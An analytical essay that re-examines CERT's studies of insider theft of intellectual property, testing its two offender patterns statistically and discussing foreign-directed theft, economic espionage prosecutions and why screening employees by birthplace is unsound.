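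CERT's model includes a reinforcing loop, R4, between the insider's planning and his commitment to the competitor or the side business. As he plans, he invests time and resources, which strengthen his commitment, and the stronger commitment leads to more planning. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know whether R4 operated in their cases. They base it on psychological research on sunk costs, most of which concerns other kinds of decisions, and on one case of their own.

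In that case, a woman looking for a new job met someone online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. At first she was reluctant to send him anything confidential. But he kept asking, and as what she believed was a friendship grew, she sent him more and more of her employer's information and seemed unable to stop. CERT also describes what is apparently the same case in another account, in which an outsider with a fictitious company got an employee to send him large amounts of proprietary material by email, by post and through a commercial carrier.

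The woman's case is a weak example of sunk costs, because she hadn't spent months preparing a theft and perhaps never thought of herself as having a plan. She may have complied because she liked the man, felt she owed him something, or still hoped he would hire her. Hoping to be hired is about a future reward rather than effort already spent. Repeated small requests can also wear down resistance, since someone who has sent one document will find it harder to explain why she won't send a second.

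Moore and colleagues do mention other reasons why a recruit may stay in, and these seem more persuasive than sunk costs:

- Other people depend on him to do his part, the leader above all.
- If the company discovers the scheme, he faces the same penalties as a leader inside the company.
- An outside leader can blackmail him once he has taken something.

These reasons apply from the start. Anna is liable to punishment from the first contract she copies, and she risks losing Daniel's trust from the day she agrees. But sunk costs should be weak at first and grow with every weekend. If Anna stays in mainly because she fears punishment, her employer could reduce that fear, for example by promising leniency to anyone who comes forward early. The promise would have little effect on Daniel, who can't bear to waste half a year's work.

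*Social Network Dynamics of Insider Threats*, a later attempt to model such ties, covers espionage and includes the obligations and expectations between people, but it draws no firm conclusions.

B2 and R4 both grow with planning, and CERT's diagram doesn't show which is stronger. If CERT is right about R4, the timing of a pointed question from a colleague should matter. In the first month it might make Daniel drop the idea, since he has little to lose by doing so. By the sixth month it could just as easily make him hurry or lie.

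### How the risk grows with each recruit

The following sum is an illustration with an invented number, and CERT has published nothing like it. Suppose that each person Daniel approaches has a 20% chance of reporting him, and that each of them decides independently of the others. The chance that one person keeps quiet is 80%. For several people, these chances multiply:

chance that nobody reports = 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of people he approaches

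If Daniel approaches one person, he has an 80% chance of keeping his secret. That chance falls to 51% with three people, below 50% with four, and 33% with five. Based on these odds alone, a company that divided its secrets among five departments would be fairly safe from anyone like Daniel.

But Daniel chooses carefully whom to ask. He asks Anna because they have been friends for years and he knows she is bored. *The link between fraud and transparency*, in SF Magazine, found that employees who know more about what goes on elsewhere in their organization can better tell which colleagues might join a scheme. If careful choice lowers the chance that each person reports him to 5%, Daniel can ask five people and still have a 77% chance that nobody does, close to the 80% he would have if he asked one person with a 20% chance of reporting him. The benefit probably shrinks with each person he asks,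 since he will start with those he trusts most. It also depends on who can open the files he still needs. If only two people can open the support notes and Daniel barely knows either of them, he has no one safe to ask.

The calculation can also understate the chance that someone reports Daniel, because he has to approach more people than he recruits. If he needs three helpers and half of those he asks refuse, he will speak to about six people. If each has a 20% chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is 26%. Those who refuse are more dangerous to him than those who join, because they have no share in the new business to protect and have done nothing they could be punished for.

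Someone who agrees to help will find it harder to report the leader as time passes. Once Anna has copied the contracts, she can't expose Daniel without admitting her own part, and she may reasonably expect her employer to blame her too. Her chance of reporting him might be 20% on the day he asks and close to zero a month later. Most of Daniel's risk of being reported would then come from the first conversation. Even if Anna did report him, she would have to reach someone who believed her, and a rumor that a manager is planning to leave may not seem worth investigating.

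People also influence each other's decisions, which the sum leaves out. CERT doesn't state how many people the department head at the securities firm took with him, but if he had asked ten, the sum would put his chance of getting to that weekend without a report at 11%. He managed it, perhaps because his employees were deciding as a group. Each of them could see colleagues agreeing, which makes a scheme look safer and more normal than it is. Reporting it would have meant losing the new job and betraying those colleagues, and even someone who only declined would have come in on Monday to an empty department.

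## How well the evidence separates the two patterns

Real thieves are harder to sort than Martin and Daniel, who were each invented to fit one pattern exactly. A man who takes his own code to a competitor may have promised it to them weeks earlier, or he may have thought of taking it only on his last afternoon at work, and the court file may not show which. If CERT has found two different kinds of theft, the 27 cases in one group should differ from the 21 in the other in ways besides the feature CERT used to divide them.

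### Eight features in 48 cases

Moore and colleagues end their 2011 study with a table that gives percentages for eight features. The groups are so small that one case changes a percentage by four or five points, so the table below converts the percentages into counts. The conversion is reliable because the combined counts in every row match the overall percentage that CERT also gives.

| | Entitled Independent (27) | Ambitious Leader (21) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
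|---|---|---|---|
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 9 (33%) | 15 (71%) | 0.019 |
| Showed dissatisfaction | 9 (33%) | 2 (10%) | 0.083 |
| Started stealing more than a month before leaving | 5 (19%) | 9 (43%) | 0.11 |
| Helped to develop what was stolen | 10 (37%) | 13 (62%) | 0.14 |
| Used explicit deception | 6 (22%) | 9 (43%) | 0.21 |
| Stole within own area of responsibility | 20 (74%) | 18 (86%) | 0.48 |
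| Stole within a month of resigning | 14 (52%) | 13 (62%) | 0.56 |
| Had signed an IP agreement | 11 (41%) | 10 (48%) | 0.77 |

CERT didn't publish the last column. It comes from Fisher's exact test, a calculation that suits small groups. Take planning as an example. In 24 of the 48 cases the insider planned more than a month ahead. Suppose planning had nothing to do with the two patterns, and someone dealt those 24 planners out at random, with 27 places in one group and 21 in the other. On average, 13.5 of them would land among the lone thieves. The probability that exactly nine would is

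C(27, 9) × C(21, 15) / C(48, 24) ≈ 0.0079

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. Adding the probabilities of eight, seven and fewer gives 0.0095. An equally lopsided result in the other direction is just as likely, which doubles the figure to 0.019, or about one time in fifty.

Only the difference in planning has a p-value below 0.05, which researchers conventionally take as a sign that something other than chance is involved. Dissatisfaction, which CERT treats as the main difference in motive, comes fairly close to that threshold. For deception, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in five.

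Even the result for planning looks weaker when counted as one of eight comparisons. If none of the eight features were connected with the patterns, there would be roughly a one in seven chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.019 or lower. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00625. Planning's p-value is about three times that, so it does not pass.

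The two groups may still differ. If lone thieves really lie in 22% of cases and insiders in the other group in 43%, a study of this size would detect the difference at most about one time in three. For a four-in-five chance, CERT would have needed about 80 cases of each kind, nearly twice as many as its whole collection of IP thefts held at the time.

Of CERT's eight features, whether the thief planned ahead is the most useful for guessing the pattern, and it adds six correct guesses in 48 cases. An investigator who guessed Ambitious Leader for every thief who planned ahead and Entitled Independent for everyone else would be right in 33 cases, compared with 27 if he always guessed Entitled Independent.

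Access to the stolen information might separate the patterns better, but it isn't among the eight. In Moore and colleagues' 2009 figures, about 12 of 18 lone thieves had permission for everything they took. The study gives two figures for the share of lead insiders in the other group who lacked such permission, 69% and 55%. The probability of a difference between the groups at least that large arising by chance is about 0.04 with the first figure and about 0.3 with the second.

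### Why the difference in planning proves little

CERT's researchers drew the two patterns from the same 48 cases used to test whether the patterns differ. Sorting cases by one trait also produces differences in related traits, even if the cases vary along a continuum. A significant result therefore can't show that the thefts fall into two distinct kinds.

Planning is also almost part of the definition of the leader pattern. In 2009, Moore and colleagues wrote that the leader cases involved recruiting insiders "by definition", and that recruiting requires more planning. The aims CERT lists for these cases, such as developing a competing product or working with a competitor, also take some preparation. By contrast, ten of the 27 lone thieves took the files just in case, so they had no specific purpose to plan for.

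The result also depends on how CERT sorted a few doubtful cases. If the researchers had counted two of the leader group's 15 planners as lone thieves, the probability would rise from 0.019 to about 0.075, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Moore and colleagues don't report whether other readers, working separately, would have sorted the cases the same way.

The cases that CERT added after 2009 allow a crude check, because they had no influence on the original idea. The earlier percentages suggest about 18 lone thieves and 17 leader cases, so if CERT kept them all, it added nine lone thieves and four leader cases. By subtraction, two or three of the nine new lone thieves planned more than a month ahead, as did one of the four new leaders. Two of the nine and one of the four were dissatisfied. The difference in dissatisfaction would have passed the 0.05 threshold on the 2009 figures, but not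 on those from two years later. Deception, by contrast, appeared in about three of the four new leader cases. The two differences that looked strongest at first, in planning and dissatisfaction, did not repeat in the new cases, though thirteen cases are too few to settle anything and some of the 2009 percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of cases.

### A hypothesis that runs against the table

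One of the main hypotheses in the 2011 study by Moore and colleagues is that IP thieves almost always steal within their own area of responsibility and have usually helped to develop what they steal. They add that this is more likely to be true of Entitled Independents than of Ambitious Leaders.

The figures on the next page of their study suggest the opposite. Of the lone thieves, 74% stole within their own area and 37% had helped to develop the material, compared with 86% and 62% of the insiders in the leader cases. "Usually" is also too strong, since only 23 of all 48 thieves had helped to develop what they took.

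The safe conclusion is that CERT's cases give the hypothesis no support. They don't justify the reverse conclusion, that leaders are the ones who steal their own work, because both gaps could easily be chance, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.14.

The researchers may have been thinking of access. In 2009 lone thieves did more often have permission for everything they took, and it is easy to confuse permission to open material with having produced it. Daniel wrote part of the source code, so he steals within his own area and helped to develop what he steals, but he has no permission to open the contracts. If CERT's researchers counted a thief as stealing within his own area whenever some of the material came from it, many leaders would qualify.

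Whatever the cause, the reversal undermines the name "Entitled Independent". The insiders in the leader cases look at least as entitled as the lone thieves, whether we count those who had helped to create the material or those who had signed an agreement about it. In 2009 Moore and colleagues wrote that the facts "strongly suggest" these insiders too felt entitled to what they stole. The 2011 version omits that sentence, although the share who had helped to develop the material was still above half.

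CERT's diagrams don't separate the motives either. The Ambitious Leader diagram contains both of the loops through which entitlement grows. According to the study's text, this diagram leaves out dissatisfaction, but the full version at the back of the study includes both dissatisfaction and the refused requests that cause it. Someone who compared only the diagrams for the two patterns would conclude that the leader's theft is the same as the lone thief's, with planning and recruitment added.

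### At most nine cases with a second insider

Most of the insiders classed as leaders recruited no colleague, although the name suggests they had followers. According to an appendix to the 2011 study, the insider colluded with at least one other insider in approximately 19% of the 48 cases, or about nine. Even if all nine belong to the leader group, the other 12 of its 21 cases had no recruited colleague. Collusion was slightly less common among IP thieves than in CERT's collection as a whole, where 24% of insiders had accomplices.

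CERT explains recruiting by the leader's lack of access, but leaders who lacked access did not always recruit another insider. In eleven cases the lead insider had permission for only part of what he wanted. At most nine cases involved a second insider, so at least two of those eleven must have got access another way, like the woman who asked her supervisor for a special project. The true number is probably higher, because the department head at the securities firm seems to have recruited for other reasons.

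The remaining cases share an influence from outside. Someone outside the organization actively recruited the insider in 25% of the 48 cases, or 12. Together with the nine cases that had a second insider, these would account for all 21 leader cases, but only if no case had both and no lone thief had either. CERT doesn't report how the groups overlap. In the 2009 figures, at most about five of the 35 cases had a second insider and at most eight had an outside recruiter, so about four of the 17 leader cases had neither. CERT also counts attachment to a foreign country as a kind of recruitment, which presumably accounts for those four.

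So the label covers three situations that call for different precautions. A colleague may organize the theft, an outsider may talk an employee into it, or an employee may act for a cause without anyone persuading him. A rule that no one person may open all the files obstructs the colleague who organizes, since he must bring in others. It does much less to stop an outsider who has already recruited someone with the necessary access. An employee acting for a cause may have no accomplice who could report him.

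Eight of the Ambitious Leader cases are also hard to distinguish from lone theft. In those cases, an insider was working with a competitor to help his new employer, but nine of the Entitled Independents also used the information to get a new job or to benefit a new employer. The difference must be how far the competitor took part before the theft, and neither the thief nor the competitor has any reason to be honest about that.

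Three cases that Hanley and colleagues describe, from their overlapping set of 50, show how hard the sorting can be:

- An employee asked his superiors for confidential data on product costs and materials. Two months later he accepted a job with a competitor, and before he started there he emailed internal information to two of his new supervisors. He worked alone, but like a leader he obtained wider access and served a particular competitor.
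- Two contract programmers claimed that software they had written belonged to them and demanded that the company stop using it. The company carried on, so they downloaded the source code through remote access that nobody had shut off when their contracts ended. They are the clearest example of entitlement in CERT's publications, and there were two of them, apparently without a leader.
- An employee with an offer from a competitor persuaded a coworker to copy his files to an external drive, supposedly to free up disk space. He needed someone else's help and got it by deceiving him.

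Hanley and colleagues don't assign these cases to a pattern. The two programmers fit neither, unless one of them led the other.

### Thieves who never reach a court

Prosecuted cases may also distort the comparison between the groups. Hanley and colleagues cite a survey by *CSO* magazine, the Secret Service, Deloitte and CERT in which respondents said they had handled 72% of insider events internally, without legal action or the police. The figure covers every kind of insider event, so the share for IP theft may differ.

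In *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Shaw and Stock suggest that some employers don't report thefts because they fear for their reputation, while others think the offence too small or expect little from the police. The paper concludes that prosecuted cases probably lean toward the more serious thefts.

If leaders are more likely to be prosecuted than lone thieves, CERT's nearly even split is weak evidence of how common each pattern is. A company that finds its scheduler on Martin's laptop may settle for getting it back, but a company that loses three employees and its largest customers to Daniel is more likely to go to court. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten lone thieves and one in three leaders are prosecuted. CERT's 27 and 21 cases would then represent 270 and 63 thefts, and leaders would account for about a fifth of thefts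 instead of 44%.

The effect on the differences between the groups is harder to predict. Prosecutors like evidence of planning and lies, so they may pick out the few lone thieves who planned and lied. The lone thieves in court would then look more like leaders than lone thieves in general do, and CERT's figures would understate the real difference. But if companies sue mainly over elaborate schemes, the leaders in the sample would be the extreme ones, and the figures would overstate the difference.

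### Other ways of dividing the thieves

Shaw and Stock's two types, the Entitled Disgruntled Thief and the Machiavellian Leader, are CERT's types under new names, so they are not independent support for CERT's division. *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* is a review of existing research that also draws on the two psychologists' own casework. They credit both types to Moore and colleagues and take the percentages from the same cases, and Shaw co-authored the CERT study.

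Shaw and Stock change the content of the patterns as well as the names. CERT's 60% figure counts men who had helped to develop the material or had signed an IP agreement. Shaw and Stock report that these men had done both, so a condition that perhaps five men met now appears to describe sixteen. They also describe the leader as cool, detached and calculating. The CERT study didn't measure these traits, so the description probably comes from cases Shaw and Stock had worked on themselves.

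A Ponemon Institute survey that they cite is more useful because it covers people who never went to court. Among departing employees with a negative attitude toward their company, 61% had taken data, compared with 26% of those with a favorable one. Grievance therefore seems to matter, but most of the contented employees who took data presumably did so without a leader's promise to tempt them. If contented people often take data anyway, the lack of a grievance is poor evidence of a leader.

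Oklahoma State University's *Malicious insiders may want to sabotage your business* (2016) describes a text-mining study of more than 133 cases in companies, intelligence agencies and military units. Most of the offenders were narcissistic, antisocial and disgruntled. But the study covers malicious insiders of all kinds, and disgruntlement may be more common among saboteurs than among people who take designs to a new job.

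*The prince of insiders* does have its own sample, the 86 court cases, but it doesn't sort thieves into types. It identifies 41 behaviors and events, such as approaching a competitor or traveling overseas, and puts them in order for each case. It then looks for pairs in which one followed the other more often than chance would predict. These pairs form a web of short steps with no single route through it, and many of the steps recur. Some insiders stayed with the organization after the first theft and kept stealing, and some had joined it to steal.

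This web doesn't test CERT's two patterns, because the study never compares lone thieves with recruited ones. It does bear on who made the first move, which matters a good deal to CERT's classification. In four cases an insider approached a competitor and then traveled overseas, and in three a rival organization approached the insider, who then traveled overseas. In these few cases, the next step was the same whichever side made the first move.

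Several links in the web rest on only three to six cases. If chance alone would produce a given pair of behaviors an average of 0.5 times per study, it will produce that pair three or more times in about one study out of seventy. The 41 behaviors can form more than 1,600 ordered pairs, so some of the links are probably due to chance.

The sample also differs from CERT's. In the study's example case, a contractor at a medical facility photographed patients' personal details so that his accomplices could empty their bank accounts. CERT would classify this as fraud. If the 86 cases include others like it, that would help explain why the study emphasizes insiders who look for buyers, while CERT found only two sellers among 48 thieves.

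*Malicious Insider Threat Types* (Hofmeier, Haunschild and Lechner, 2023) avoids the bias of court records by drawing instead on interviews with 13 experts and on 40 attacks that players invented in a tabletop game. Each team made up an insider with a position, an aim, a motive and an excuse, and the other teams scored how plausible the role and the attack were and how much damage the attack could do. The paper derives eleven types of malicious insider from this material.

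Four of the eleven types take information for someone's gain: the employee who carries data to a competitor when he changes jobs, the industrial spy whom an outsider has bribed, the state spy whom foreign agents have bribed or blackmailed, and the technician who sells IP on a black market. The first resembles the Entitled Independent. The two spies would fall under Ambitious Leader, so this typology separates two situations that CERT groups together. It has no type for the manager who takes his colleagues with him, even though the word "leader" fits that case best.

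The omission is only weak evidence that such managers are rare. Players invented the attacks for a meat plant, a logistics hub and a public authority's travel office, where few people could use stolen designs to start a rival company. The attacks also reflect what players found plausible, which may differ from what thieves do.

Hofmeier and colleagues also describe an older scheme, from the German Insurance Association, that sorts people instead of cases. One of its four types is the dependent, who works under a main offender or owes him a favor, and fears the consequences of refusing. Anna would be a dependent, and Daniel would be the type who seeks out or creates opportunities. CERT places them both in one Ambitious Leader case and describes them with one set of percentages. The German scheme seems more helpful for an employer who wants to know which of its staff might be drawn into a theft.

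### What a proper test would need

Moore and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for other researchers to confirm or refute, and planned to test these hypotheses on random samples from larger populations. They also warn that serious problems of method and data must be solved before such research can be "soundly prescriptive" about what employers should do.

CERT's own follow-up, *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013), examined only how long before leaving an insider commits his last theft. The researchers were stricter than those in the earlier studies: they wrote down coding rules, gave several readers the same cases, and compared the answers with a master version. But of the 93 IP thefts then in the collection, 45 were unsuitable and 22 lacked exact dates, which left 26. The researchers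 didn't divide these by pattern. If they had, the 2011 proportions would have given them about 15 lone thieves and 11 leader cases, too few to compare. Also in 2013, Collins and colleagues treated thefts for foreign beneficiaries as a separate subject.

A fair test of the two patterns would use new cases and a rule written in advance, such as counting a case in the leader group only if another person asked the insider to steal. One set of readers would sort the cases by this rule, and a second set, who didn't know how the cases had been sorted, would record planning, lies and complaints. If the gap in planning is as wide as it was in CERT's sample, 25 to 30 cases of each kind would probably be enough to confirm it, while confirming the gap in deception would take about 80.

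## Theft for a foreign company or government

Suppose Martin was born in Denmark and the competitor who offers him a job is in Copenhagen. He still works alone and still copies the scheduler nine days before he hands in his notice. In 2011, CERT's researchers would probably have called him an Ambitious Leader, although they would probably have called him an Entitled Independent if the competitor had been across town.

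In 12 of the 48 cases that Moore and colleagues studied, the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or company. All 12 are in the Ambitious Leader group and make up more than half of its 21 cases.

### Is a person led if nobody led him?

CERT treats attachment to a country as implicit recruitment. Moore and colleagues reason that the insiders were more loyal to their native country than to their employer, and that the goal of benefiting that country took the place of a leader's promise.

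This argument has some merit. Someone who hopes to build up an industry in his home country has a purpose beyond his next salary, and CERT's definition of the leader who recruits includes such a larger purpose. He may also have to prepare for longer, since he needs a job or a business abroad and perhaps a new place to live.

But only a person, not a country, can tell him which files to take, pay him, blackmail him or depend on him to finish the job. Moore and colleagues also write that every Ambitious Leader case has "an influencing individual" acting on the thief, and no such individual acts on a man moved only by affection for the place where he grew up. If attachment were enough to count as recruitment, a competitor would implicitly recruit every employee who dreams of working there.

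The study doesn't explain how the researchers established that these thieves were loyal to another country. The destination of the files is poor evidence of loyalty, because people often look for work where they speak the language and have family. *Insider Threats and Commercial Espionage*, a 2021 paper from INSA, an American intelligence trade association, describes a cancer researcher arrested while trying to take vials of cells to Beijing. According to the paper, he wanted to advance his career by publishing the results under his own name.

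CERT's earlier work contains similar cases. The 2009 version of the note that Collins and colleagues later updated covers ten thefts for foreign beneficiaries. In four, the insiders wanted to start a rival business, and all four involved a second insider. In the other six, the insiders had accepted jobs with competitors abroad before they left. Several of those six look much like lone thefts, except that the new employer was abroad.

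Putting every foreign case in one group also affects the comparison of the two patterns, because any difference between the groups may partly be a difference between foreign and domestic theft. Moore and colleagues don't give separate figures for the 12 foreign cases, so readers can't tell how much of the gap in planning, for example, comes from them.

### Who approached whom in 29 cases

By 2013 CERT had dropped the rule. Collins and colleagues examined 29 cases in which an insider used IT to steal from an organization in the United States to benefit one abroad, and asked what the foreign organization had done.

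| The foreign organization's part | Cases | CERT's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Made the first contact and supplied money or technical means | 6 | all Ambitious Leader |
| Knew about the insider's actions in some way, but it is unclear who made the first contact | 12 | all Ambitious Leader |
| Gave no apparent help with the theft; the insider approached it with an offer | 11 | 9 Entitled Independent |

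These counts imply 20 Ambitious Leaders and 9 Entitled Independents, while the study's overall split is 19 and 10. The researchers probably counted one case differently in the two places. The study also gives a total of 22 insiders who stole for an organization in their native country, but its figures for the separate groups add up to 21. Neither error affects the overall pattern much.

The close match between foreign involvement and the Ambitious Leader pattern follows largely from the pattern's definition, which already covers insiders whom an outsider recruits. The foreign side clearly initiated the theft in only six cases, about a fifth of the total. When the researchers found some communication but couldn't tell how much influence the foreign side had, they classed the case as externally influenced. The share of thefts initiated from abroad could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 62%,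 or higher if some approaches left no trace.

The two remaining cases in the bottom row are probably those in which insiders worked in teams. In one, two telecommunications engineers founded a start-up, built a prototype from their employer's secrets and then looked for a foreign partner. The other is the case of the engineer who stole from four high-tech companies with an accomplice. He also tried to recruit more insiders, so he fits the leader pattern better than most people in that class, but CERT found that the impulse came from him and not from abroad.

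### What else the 29 cases had in common

More than 70% of the insiders who stole for a foreign company or government were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% of those who stole for a domestic beneficiary. A likely reason is that a design can be used in any country, while a list of hospital contacts in Ohio is valuable mainly to competitors there.

These insiders also went further beyond their own work than the lone thief who copies what he works on every day. Of the 23 for whom CERT knew the scope of the theft, 18 took material from both inside and outside their jobs. Of the 21 whose access is known, 11 had permission to see what they stole, six had accounts but no such permission, and four had no authorized access and relied on bribing employees, stealing credentials or tricking people. Insiders didn't always need help to take material from outside their jobs, because in at least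 14 of the 29 cases they could open information that the company should have restricted.

Almost all of these insiders planned the theft beforehand (26 cases) and tried to conceal it (27 cases). These figures aren't comparable with the lower ones from 2011, which included only planning more than a month before departure and only explicit deception. The figures here would also include a plan made the evening before, or the deletion of a few files.

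Still, at least six of the nine Entitled Independents must have planned the theft, even if every insider who didn't plan, or whose plans are unknown, was among those nine. By the same reasoning, at least seven tried to conceal it. This is hard to reconcile with CERT's description of people who take files openly because they feel entitled to them.

Collins and colleagues also report that theft for a foreign organization costs the victim four times as much, on average, as theft for a domestic one. A difference is to be expected, because American courts can compel a domestic competitor to return stolen designs but have much less power over a company abroad.

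The size of the difference is less certain, because CERT's averages depend heavily on a few enormous cases. Across CERT's IP thefts, the average potential loss was $109 million and the median was $950,000, according to InformIT. A single theft valued at $1 billion would add about $34 million to the average of a group of 29. The typical foreign case may therefore not be four times as costly as the typical domestic one. In one of the ten cases from 2009, the victim didn't believe the disclosure had materially affected its business.

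### Two men whom a foreign company paid

In two of the cases that Collins and colleagues summarize, a foreign company took an active part in the theft. In the first, an outside party invited a senior research engineer to give a lecture in the country where he was born. During the trip, a company there offered him consulting work. For more than five years it paid him for his employer's trade secrets, and he had the money, over $150,000 in total, sent to relatives. His employer found out by accident while interviewing a job applicant who had once worked for the foreign company. The engineer received probation and home detention, and the foreign company was fined more than $4 million.

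The second man was a senior research and development associate who worked with three executives of a competitor in his native country. He made more than 15 trips to hand over storage devices for cash, and the competitor covered his travel. He was also disgruntled with his employer, which is rare in CERT's leader cases. He seems to have had a grievance, a buyer and a link to the country. The summary doesn't show which mattered most, and he might have turned the executives down without the grievance.

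### Beneficiary and director

Both companies were beneficiaries of the theft. They were also directors, at least to some extent, because they paid for secrets and kept the arrangement going. A company can also benefit without directing the theft, as in the case of one researcher in the 2009 collection. He downloaded thousands of documents, more than ten times as many as the next heaviest user, and took them to a new job with a competitor abroad. His new employer seems to have known nothing about the files, and when the authorities contacted the company, it seized his laptop and returned them.

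For a company trying to protect its designs, whether someone outside is directing the thief matters more than whether the designs go abroad. An outsider directing the theft can ask for a particular file, supply money and tools, and try another employee if the first refuses. An employee acting alone to impress a foreign firm has only his own access and must guess what the firm wants.

American law doesn't draw the line there. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offenses:

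| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | anyone other than the owner | a foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one |
| The thief's state of mind | intends to benefit someone else, and intends or knows that this will injure the owner | intends or knows that the act will benefit that government, instrumentality or agent |
| Must someone have directed him? | no | no |

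Whether a theft is legally economic espionage or theft of trade secrets doesn't show whether it had a leader. An engineer who sends designs to a foreign ministry that never asked for them can be guilty of economic espionage. If a private foreign company recruits an engineer and pays him for years, he may be guilty only of stealing trade secrets, unless he knows that a government will benefit too.

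The FBI's definition, as INSA quotes it, is narrower. It limits economic espionage to intelligence activity that a foreign power sponsors or coordinates, so someone always directs it. A reader who sees a case described as "economic espionage" needs to know which definition the writer used.

In practice, foreign direction still matters in court, because prosecutors have to prove what the thief intended and contact with foreign officials is some of the best evidence of that. Without it, they may prove trade secret theft but not espionage, as in the case of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. In August 2026 a judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld his conviction for trade secret theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

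### The titanium dioxide case

DuPont, the American chemical company, had a closely guarded process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper. According to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026), prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials made the process a priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, who recruited DuPont employees to steal it. They also alleged that Liew signed contracts worth roughly $28 million with the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and its subsidiaries between 1998 and 2011.

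The American part of this story is well supported. In 2014 a jury convicted Liew of economic espionage. It also convicted Robert Maegerle, a former DuPont engineer whom Liew had paid, of stealing trade secrets, the South China Morning Post reported. Liew received 15 years in prison. He closely resembles CERT's typical leader, an outsider who pays someone with inside knowledge.

Proving the Pangang companies' role was much harder than proving Liew's. Prosecutors charged the companies in 2012, the first use of the Act against an enterprise owned by the Chinese government. Courts repeatedly rejected attempts to serve the summons because delivering it to an American affiliate didn't satisfy the rules at the time. The companies then argued that they shared the Chinese state's immunity. One of their lawyers said in *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) that these two disputes took about 11 years.

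The trial opened on July 7, 2026. Pangang's lawyers did not contest much of the evidence about Liew, and the case came to depend on what Pangang's managers had believed. The lawyers argued that Liew had repeatedly assured Pangang he could lawfully transfer the technology, that Pangang believed him, and that he had hidden the theft from his customer as well as from DuPont.

The contracts couldn't establish whether the company knew the technology was stolen, because it would have signed contracts and paid even if it believed the supplier was legitimate. Better evidence would probably come from the company's internal messages and its managers' memories, but most of the managers are in China and the events are up to 28 years old.

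On July 13 the government dropped all the charges "with prejudice", so it can't bring them again. It gave no reason, but Pangang's lawyers suggested three to Todd: the judge had restricted the government's evidence before the trial, the first witnesses had done badly under cross-examination, and the case was very old. The government had also been late to disclose FBI interview notes that it had earlier said didn't exist. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal of Economic Espionage* (2026), called this a significant error but cautioned against assuming that it led to the dismissal.

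So the collapse doesn't establish that Beijing played no part, and it may have resulted as much from delay as from gaps in the proof. An earlier case better shows how hard such proof is. In 2024 a judge acquitted the Chinese chip maker Fujian Jinhua in a case over secrets belonging to the American company Micron, because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated the data, according to The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024). The trial of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which began in September 2026, involves a similar dispute. According to The Next Web (2026), the defense wants jurors to see a large company with some badly behaved employees instead of an enterprise organized to steal.

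Prosecutors can sometimes prove that someone else directed a theft, as the fine of more than $4 million in the lecturer's case shows. But American courts can reach an insider in California far more easily than a manager in Sichuan, so records of American prosecutions will tend to include the thief and omit whoever sent him. Some of the 12 unclear cases in CERT's study may have been directed by someone who couldn't be identified.

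### Why birthplace can't be used to screen employees

In about three-quarters of the 29 cases, the foreign organization was in the insider's country of birth. CERT knew the citizenship or origin of nine insiders in the ten cases from 2009. It described seven as Chinese and two as Taiwanese. An employer might conclude that it should watch its foreign-born engineers more closely.

These figures cover only people who stole, so they can't justify treating employees born abroad as suspects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company employs 2,000 engineers born abroad and that one such engineer in 10,000 steals for a foreign organization. There is an 82% chance that the company has no such thief. If it treated all 2,000 as suspects, it would most probably find nobody, and it would still miss the thieves who take designs to a domestic rival. In 36 of the 48 cases from 2011, the intended beneficiary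 was not foreign.

The figures also depend on where investigators look. INSA reports that more than half of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act had a link to China, and that in April 2021 the FBI had more than 2,000 open investigations with links to the Chinese government. China may seek American secrets more often than other countries do, but the share of prosecutions can't establish this, because investigators who search one group hardest will find more thieves there even if every group steals at the same rate.

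Some people came under suspicion even though prosecutors could not prove they had stolen anything. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a program called the China Initiative, which gave priority to Chinese economic espionage and other national security offenses. *'Overheated'* (Queen, 2021) describes internal documents showing that people in the government thought the cases against several visiting Chinese scientists were weak and unrelated to economic espionage. *MIT Prof Defeats China-Ties Case As Feds Reverse Course* (Villani, 2022) reports that in January 2022 prosecutors dropped charges against a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor whom they had accused of concealing ties to China, because new information had undermined the case.

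Failed cases like these show that prosecutors made mistakes, but not how often, or whether they made more with Chinese defendants. To measure bias, researchers would have to compare people of different origins who did similar things, and see how often prosecutors charged each group, dropped the charges or won convictions.

CERT's own collection has this problem too. Only five of the ten foreign cases had ended in a conviction when CERT published them in 2009. In one of the other five, prosecutors had dropped the charges against two postdoctoral researchers for lack of evidence that the material was proprietary, but CERT still counted them as thieves.

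A company that screens employees by birthplace could also lose some of its best information about theft. The associate who sold secrets for cash was caught after his employer's rival advanced suspiciously fast and a colleague reported that there might be an insider. Engineers have less reason to make such a report if they know their employer suspects them because of where they were born.

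## When each kind of theft can be noticed

Employers depend on such reports because monitoring software has little to find until a thief copies the files. According to the chapter from InformIT, an employer can't really detect IP theft until the information is on its way out, which may leave very little time to stop it. By contrast, a saboteur has to prepare his attack, for example by planting malicious code, and a company may catch him during that preparation.

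### Why CERT expected leaders to be easier to notice

Martin does almost nothing his company could notice, because he copies files he opens every day, plans little and has no great need to lie. Daniel is easier to notice because he has to meet Anna, get hold of files he can't open and bring other people into his plan.

Moore and colleagues concluded that employers have many more ways to detect an increased risk of theft in Ambitious Leader cases, and that watching for early signs is more likely to catch leaders than lone thieves.

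All 21 leader cases had behavioral or technical warning signs. One insider traveled abroad in a suspicious pattern over several years and logged in remotely while claiming to be on sick leave. In about six of the cases (29%), an insider sent information or plans electronically from a company computer.

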